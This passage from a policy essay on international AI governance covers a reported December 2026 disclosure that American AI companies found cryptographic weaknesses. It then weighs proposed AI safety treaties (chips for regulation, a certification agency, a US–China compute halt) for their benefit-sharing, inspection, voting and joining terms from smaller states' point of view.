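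The leading states object to publishing model weights on security grounds, because a developer that does so gives up every method of limiting access described above. If open models continue to trail closed ones by months, restricting a dangerous model gives time for repairs but does not keep the capability away from anyone for long.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography now in use. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their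 Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials about "what to disclose and when". They have not named the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods.

As far as public reports show, Britain was the only other government to receive a briefing. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid after hearing from the Americans. Washington may have told other close allies privately. Everyone else had to rely on public statements, which were hard to reconcile. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled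 markets.

Secrecy has an obvious justification here, because naming an algorithm would tell every hostile intelligence service where to look, and replacing cryptography takes years. The remedy is public, since any country can use the newer American post-quantum standards free of charge. OpenAI and Anthropic say these standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reports that both companies recommended a faster switch.

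A central bank in Ghana or Bolivia does not know which of its systems to replace first, and the order matters because it has few specialists and a small budget. Anthropic and OpenAI do know, and they brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests that "no immediate threat" is not a reason to wait. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third developer, perhaps in China, might find them too. As this becomes more likely each month, secrecy does less to protect those who don't know about the weaknesses.

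The NSA's role makes the arrangement harder to accept, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A government that Washington spies on has reason to wonder whether the delay serves its safety or the NSA's work. There is no evidence that the agency has used the weaknesses, and they will become less useful because everyone has been warned to change systems, but a non-aligned government cannot check whether the agency has used them. A neutral body could have received the names of the algorithms in confidence and advised each country on what to replace first, but no such body exists for AI discoveries.

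### Compared with a supplier group

Smaller states have long complained about supplier groups such as the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on chemical and biological goods. Present AI controls resemble these groups in that sellers decide and buyers find out afterwards, but in most other ways they give buyers less to rely on.

| | Supplier group | US chip rules | Restricted models | Encryption findings |
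|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members agree on the lists, and each issues its own licences | One government | The developer | Two companies, in consultation with US officials |
| What outsiders can read | Control lists | The rule, but not the evidence against a country | Some partners' names | A general warning |
| Way in for a smaller state | Join, as Mexico and India did | Lobbying, or a deal with Washington | Ask the company | None announced |
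| Promise it can cite | Access clauses in the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties | None | None | None |

The most important difference is in the last row. Iran or Cuba can argue that export controls violate the chemical weapons treaty. They have not won, but exporters have had to answer them at every review conference. Brazil has no such argument against the chip rule, because the United States has never signed an AI agreement that promises access to chips. Brazil can only object that the rule is unfair or buy chips from Huawei instead.

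A supplier group also changes its rules slowly, since its members must agree, whereas American chip policy toward Brazil went from requiring no licence to a cap, back to no licence, and then to a licence for each sale in under two years. Such changes lower p in the joining condition, the probability a government would assign to an American promise of compute lasting through the life of a treaty. But the chip rules cover nearly all the best equipment, a degree of control that nuclear suppliers lacked for much of the 1970s. As long as Huawei can't match Nvidia's chips in quality and number, a government that dislikes the terms will often accept them anyway.

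## Which terms have been proposed for AI safety agreements, and would they work?

A smaller state can now get chips and models from American or Chinese suppliers without accepting any safety limits, but nobody has promised that the supply will last. Under most proposals for AI safety agreements, a state that accepted limits would gain some claim to the technology, and a state that refused could lose access. Researchers and think tanks wrote nearly all of these proposals, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to negotiate on any of them.

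*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two reasons for sharing AI's benefits. The first is that everyone bears some of the risk, so everyone should get some of the gain. The second is that sharing can be one side of a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, under which users of genetic material such as medicinal plants compensate the countries that supply it. Sharing with every country because all bear the risk gives no government a reason to sign an agreement. Most of the proposals below are deals, which do give governments a reason to sign but leave out the people of any country whose government refuses.

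### Chips in return for regulation

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most other states. The name comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the creation of the IAEA. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe AI, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep dangerous AI away from non-members.

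Regulating frontier AI would be a small burden for most smaller states at first, because they have no frontier developers and the agreement would leave models without dangerous capabilities to national law. Export controls would be a larger burden for some, such as Malaysia, which would have to police a trade in servers worth billions of dollars.

In return, a state could choose among cheap access to frontier models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when members define these benefits, and to help shape the whole agreement from the start.

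Under one proposal, an international body would set safety standards, and each government would apply them through its own laws. The body's experts would carry out inspections, and members would evaluate one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A drawback of that model for smaller states is that most of the governments under evaluation have no vote on the rules. The task force has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

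The penalties are also one-sided. A member that broke the safety rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe names no penalty for a rich member that failed to share, while acknowledging that arms control bodies have persistently lacked money and that some people in the Global South feel the IAEA's benefits have fallen short.

### An agency that certifies countries

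*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies more on the threat of exclusion. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar any state without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint public-private project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a similar plan, in which certified states would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. It adds joint research and benefit sharing as incentives for states not at the forefront of AI.

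Many smaller states can already import advanced chips freely, but under this plan they would keep that access only if they set up a regulator that the agency approved. In the joining condition, this lowers O, the value of staying out, more than it raises the benefit B. Such pressure can work. The ban on trading some chemicals with non-members probably helped persuade states to join the chemical weapons treaty. But a poor country with no frontier developer would have to build a regulator just to import chips for its hospitals.

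Calling such a body an "IAEA for AI" can be misleading. The IAEA was founded to spread civilian nuclear technology as well as inspect it, and developing countries have long valued its technical help. An agency whose only job was to certify countries would copy the inspection role, which developing countries have resisted, without the technical help.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a looser arrangement to the UN General Assembly in September 2026. He called for exploring a UN framework convention, and perhaps an institution that would do for AI some of what the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union do in their fields (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He said any lasting approach must give every state "a meaningful stake". The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework.

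A framework convention settles principles and institutions first and leaves most binding duties to later agreements. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 but set the first binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005. Under a similar AI agreement, smaller states would have seats before anyone wrote the detailed rules. They would give up almost nothing by joining, but would also get almost nothing until members agreed on more.

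Several proposals from 2023 would instead have governments share an AI developer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a laboratory created by treaty, whose members would divide the benefits fairly. Smaller states would gain some influence over a technology they cannot build alone. But the proposal acknowledges that security might require choosing participants more selectively, so a state could help fund the laboratory and still have its researchers excluded. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people companies serve poorly. The collaborative would avoid much of the security problem because it would not need to train the most powerful models itself.

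### A halt led by the United States and China

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes an article in which members would "agree to collaborate on establishing measures" to share the benefits of safe AI. This is weaker than the nuclear treaty's promise on civilian technology, because it only commits governments to work together on deciding what measures to take.

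MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, has no article guaranteeing access to AI's benefits, though its preamble expresses a wish to preserve that access. The main incentive to join is that only members may own the chips the treaty covers. Scher and colleagues would approve chip sales between members by default, but not sales of chipmaking machines, because a country might build a chip factory and then leave the treaty.

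How much a smaller state would give up depends on what it wants to do with its chips. Each G77 member might get about 720 H100s from the UN secretary-general's proposed fund. Running at full speed, these chips would perform 10^22 operations in about four hours, and any larger training run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. In 16 days, the chips would reach 10^24 operations, the threshold for the ban.

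Adapting an existing model takes much less computation than training a new one. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. Training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of Swahili would therefore take about 4 × 10^21 operations, which requires no approval. Most African languages probably have less text than that online. The treaty would restrict India or Brazil, which want to train their own large models, far more than a country that only wants to adapt an existing one.

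An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says these two might "perhaps ultimately" remain its only members. A smaller state that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, confiscation of chips, sanctions or a military strike. The Council would need consensus to find a violation or order a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block either one against itself. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies watching the other, a capability most smaller states could not match.

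| | Chips for regulation | Certification agency | US–Chinese halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller states give | Regulation, export controls | A certified regulator | Large training runs, some research, control over their chips |
| They get | A choice of models, computing, training or cash | Permission to import chips | Permission to own chips, protection from dangerous AI |
| Who decides | Members set standards, governments apply them | The agency certifies | The United States and China |
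| If a smaller state defaults | Expulsion, loss of chips and software | Loss of chip imports | Sanctions, loss of chips, possibly force |
| If a leading state defaults | No stated penalty | Little effect if it makes its own chips | It can veto action against itself |

Companies have also proposed limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to cross shared capability limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Fauchet (2026) objects in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits reward any company or country that ignores them. A pact among developers would place no obligations on smaller states, but it would also give them no say in its terms and no share of AI's benefits.

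### Services, chips or weights?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what leading states could share. It covers the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. A government offering technology would have to choose how much control to keep over it.

| | Usefulness | Risk of misuse | Can the provider take it back? |
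|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service, such as a chatbot | Immediate, but hard to change | Lowest, since the provider can refuse requests | Yes, at once |
| Rented cloud computing | Flexible for trained staff | Moderate, since the provider can check workloads | Yes, at once |
| Chips in the country | Flexible, but needs power and engineers | Higher, since nobody may be watching | Hardly, though chips age |
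| Model weights | Adaptable and private, but needs chips | Highest, since users can remove safeguards | No |

A monitored service suits a clinic or school that wants something that works today, but price and internet access are obstacles. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as many software firms do, but Dennis and colleagues warn that customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. A chatbot subsidy would also do little for people who are offline, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

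Donors prefer benefits they can withdraw, because withdrawal lets them punish a recipient that breaks the safety rules. But they can also withdraw benefits for unrelated reasons, such as a vote at the UN. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that plans around a service and then loses it could end up more dependent than before. Giving recipients the model weights avoids this problem for them but creates one for the other parties, because a government could download the model and keep it after leaving the agreement.

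O'Keefe requires that sharing strengthen the recipient and survive its defection. None of the four forms does both well. A data centre in a neutral country might come closer, because neither donors nor recipients could shut it down alone, but someone would have to decide which countries count as neutral.

Cash is the most flexible offer and spreads no dangerous capability directly. A government could spend it on electricity, which may do more for AI in some countries than access to any model. But donors can stop paying, and cash payments would lose them political support at home.

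Leading states have reasons to prefer offering services. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to support AI applications abroad partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". This makes sense as safety policy, because fewer large clusters would be easier to monitor. But a recipient could reasonably conclude that the offer is meant to keep it a customer.

### Who is inspected and who pays?

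Under the MIRI draft, each member would register its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and get approval before moving any chips. Since the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, most inspections would take place there. In this respect the draft is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts the nuclear powers from mandatory inspections.

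Two provisions weaken that equality. Sensitive sites could get lighter physical inspection, and the great powers own most of the military and intelligence data centres that would qualify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could damage the agreement if members thought it unfair. The treaty's technical body would also have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments, but would have no similar duty to other members. Kenya, for example, could not demand to see what inspectors found in California, even though information about a university cluster in Nairobi would reach both powers' intelligence agencies.

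Under the draft, only members of the Executive Council would pay into the regular budget, so smaller states would contribute nothing to the technical body. They would still have to fund a national agency, locate existing chips and keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to banned subjects. A government with only a few clusters might find this work harder to staff than to fund.

Since the 1970s, the IAEA has let states with very little nuclear material sign a simplified agreement that suspends most inspections until their programmes grow. An AI treaty could likewise let a country with few chips file a short annual declaration. But a country could keep the easier terms too long. Saudi Arabia still had a simplified agreement while it was building its first research reactor, and gave it up only after years of pressure.

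O'Keefe would put more of the burden on the largest cloud companies, since few firms can supply the computing power that frontier training needs. This would spare smaller states much of the work as long as dangerous training still needs that much computing power, but they would have to rely on the records of these mostly American companies.

### What would a security promise mean?

A promise not to use AI-enabled attacks against states that accept limits would be hard to interpret, because programmers now use AI to write a lot of software, including hacking tools. A promise not to attack named targets, such as hospitals, power grids and payment systems, would be clearer. UN experts agreed in 2015 that governments should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but that norm is voluntary and governments have since broken it.

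MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Extending it to every member of a treaty would formally require little more of them, but a small country would have trouble proving a violation. A cyberattack is harder to trace than a nuclear attack, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while an intruder in a bank's network can hide for months and work through computers in other countries. The great powers would also refuse to give up spying, and the access a spy needs is often enough to do damage.

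The MIRI draft offers nearly the opposite of such a promise. Members could use cyberattacks or military force against any state, including another member, on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to use force only as a last resort, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would agree not to retaliate against attacks that met these conditions, and the Council would review each case, normally after the attack. Iran and North Korea would have reason to distrust that review, given who sits on the Council. The draft argues that frightened great powers would attack anyway, and that rules and inspections would make a mistaken strike less likely. This is a real benefit, but it is hard to present to a parliament as protection.

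Defensive help is more credible because the recipient can see whether it has arrived. A leading state could fund computer emergency response teams, give them early access to models that find software flaws, or warn them before publishing a patch. Dennis and colleagues point out that such help also protects the provider, since attacks spread across borders. They compare it to the way the United States warns other countries, including China, of possible satellite collisions because the debris would endanger everyone's satellites.

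Accepting this help exposes the recipient, because whoever searches a country's networks for weaknesses learns where they are. A government would have good reason to want its own staff or an international agency to run the search, using a model that someone else provides. Providers would then worry that the staff might also use the model to find flaws to attack. A monitored service that accepted only a country's own software might satisfy both sides, if the provider could confirm who owned the software.

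### Who gets a vote?

Scher and colleagues write that their Council imitates the IAEA's Board of Governors. The board has 35 members, most of them elected by the IAEA's full membership, and normally decides by majority. Their Council would have only two members and decide by consensus, so it resembles a bilateral treaty that other states can join without getting a seat on the Council.

| Model | Votes needed | Position of smaller states |
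|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese Council | Both members | Can suggest changes, attend reviews every three years |
| IAEA board | Majority of 35, two-thirds on some matters | Hold many elected seats |
| UN climate convention | Consensus | Can block, like everyone else |
| Ozone fund | Two-thirds, and a majority of each group | Can block together, not alone |

The Council could also amend the AI treaty by itself, and its amendments would bind members that had no vote. The nuclear treaty gives smaller states more protection, because an amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear power, and binds only the states that ratify it. Smaller states would therefore have less formal power over the AI treaty than over the nuclear treaty, which they already complain about. Each would have a representative in the division that defines forbidden research, but either the United States or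 China could overrule the division.

The ozone fund's rule might work for AI. Suppose a council has 20 seats, five for states that lead in AI or control its supply chain and 15 for the rest. Under a simple majority of 11, the smaller states could set a budget that the leading states had to pay, so the leading states would refuse to join. If a decision needed a majority of each group, three leading states or eight others could block it. The United States and China would probably still insist on a veto over limits on training AI models, because each would fear falling behind the other, but they would have less reason to insist on one over how to spend a fund for training people.

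### The joining condition with numbers

The joining condition, p × B + S − C > O, shows how these terms trade off. This example uses invented values of 10 for the benefit (B), 3 for security (S), 5 for the cost of joining (C) and 2 for staying out (O), and varies p, the chance that the benefit arrives.

| Case | Left-hand side | Compared with O | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 8 + 3 − 5 = 6 | More than 2 | Joins |
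| p = 0.3 | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | Less than 2 | Refuses |
| p = 0.3, C halved to 2.5 | 3 + 3 − 2.5 = 3.5 | More than 2 | Joins |

The state needs p above 0.4 to join at the full cost and above 0.15 at half the cost. Leading states that struggle to make a promise believable can therefore win support by asking for less. Simplified inspections would lower the cost of joining, as would a rule that clearly allowed states to adapt existing models. Doubling B at p = 0.3 would also persuade the state, since 6 + 3 − 5 = 4, but it would cost the donors twice as much and require the state to believe a larger promise.

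Paying part of the benefit in advance can persuade a state to join without giving it enough reason to stay. Suppose the state receives 3 of the 10 units on signing and expects the other 7 with p = 0.3. Membership also brings 3 units of other benefits and costs 5, so the expected total is 3 + 2.1 + 3 − 5 = 3.1. This is more than the 2 it would get outside the agreement, so it joins. If it can keep the first payment after leaving, as it could with model weights, staying is then worth only 2.1 + 3 − 5 = 0.1, and it leaves. Halving the membership cost, C, avoids this problem because the lower cost continues for as long as the state is a member.

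Some of the security counted in S may also reach states that don't join. If the United States and China stopped building dangerous AI, a country outside their treaty would be nearly as safe as one inside it. Suppose 2 of the 3 units of security would reach it anyway. The value of staying out then rises from 2 to 4, and at p = 0.3 the state refuses even at half the cost, because joining is worth only 3.5. Security gives a government a reason to join only if members alone receive it, which is another advantage of defensive help over a general halt. The same applies to technology. Dennis and colleagues note that AI may spread quickly through ordinary markets, and a country that can download a good free model will not sign a treaty to get one.

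### Could sharing spread the danger?

Brown and Kaplow found that some nuclear assistance was associated with later weapons programmes, and AI is harder than a reactor to confine to one purpose. Dennis and colleagues expect broader access to enable more people to misuse AI, and think the harm could sometimes outweigh the benefits of sharing.

The security risk of sharing AI depends on what is shared. A translation service or a crop-disease detector adds little to a terrorist's abilities, and a provider can monitor how people use a model it hosts. These arguments are weaker for large numbers of chips in countries with no regulator, and they don't work for the weights of a model that is dangerous in itself. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as part of benefit sharing, alongside redistributing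 economic gains and transferring technology.

Sharing might also speed up competition. An offer of benefits can persuade a country that is far behind not to race, but the same technology might convince a country close to the lead that it could win. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition that support this concern, which applies more to rich countries with their own developers, such as France or South Korea, than to Ghana. Leading states could therefore share more freely with the countries furthest behind, but governments in the middle, such as India's, would then see the kind of ranking they object to in the nuclear treaty.

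### Would the leading states pay?

Rich countries have a poor record of meeting open-ended promises. In 2023 only five of 31 aid donors in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. A proposed "windfall clause" would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. It is unclear whether shareholders would accept these payments when they came due. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

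Promises of aid are easier to keep if they do not need approval every year. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Its income would grow with the companies' profits, so poorer countries would receive more just when AI was changing their economies most. No parliament would have to vote on each payment, though someone would first have to buy the shares. Smaller states could also ask for their duty to comply to depend on the help they receive, as in the ozone treaty. The leading states may resist this in an AI treaty, because one excused violation could be much more dangerous than a few more years of CFCs.

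### Paying the states that wait

If leading states improve their offer to countries that refuse, other countries learn to refuse. China and India got a better deal on the ozone treaty after holding out, which did little harm because few countries that large held out. The harm would be greater with nearly 200 governments bargaining over AI.

One safeguard against hold-outs is to promise every member the best terms that any member receives. In a treaty with 150 smaller members, an extra unit of benefit for one hold-out would then cost the donors 150 units, so donors would have a strong reason to refuse and governments would have little reason to wait for a private deal. But an agreement may especially need some hold-outs, such as Malaysia for its customs service or Taiwan for its factories, and the rule would make it very expensive to pay them more. Leading states could pay for such help separately,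 according to the work done, such as the number of shipments inspected.

### Would universal consent come too late?

The nuclear treaty took almost five years to get from first drafts to entry into force, and AI changes faster than that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that needs 16 chips when talks begin would need fewer than two after two years, and a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to have the same effect. Fauchet expects any agreed standard to need revision within a year or two. Balakrishnan told the UN that it was already too late to call for a halt.

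An agreement can take effect before every country has joined. The ozone treaty took effect less than 16 months after it opened for signature, once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it limited had ratified it. An AI treaty could use shares of world compute instead, and the United States and China together would exceed two-thirds. The ozone treaty's members can also tighten its limits by vote, without a new round of ratifications. MIRI's draft would allow even faster changes, because the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days while the Council considered it.

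Starting with two countries saves time but has a political drawback, because smaller states would receive a text whose core was already settled, as they did in the nuclear talks. They could instead help draft the treaty without having a veto over when it takes effect. Negotiators could also separate the technical limits from the benefits, with the limits taking effect first and a deadline for agreeing on benefits. Judging by the nuclear and pandemic agreements, smaller states would fear that the leading states would have less reason to settle the benefits once the limits were in force, while the leading states would fear that the limits might never take effect if the benefits came first.
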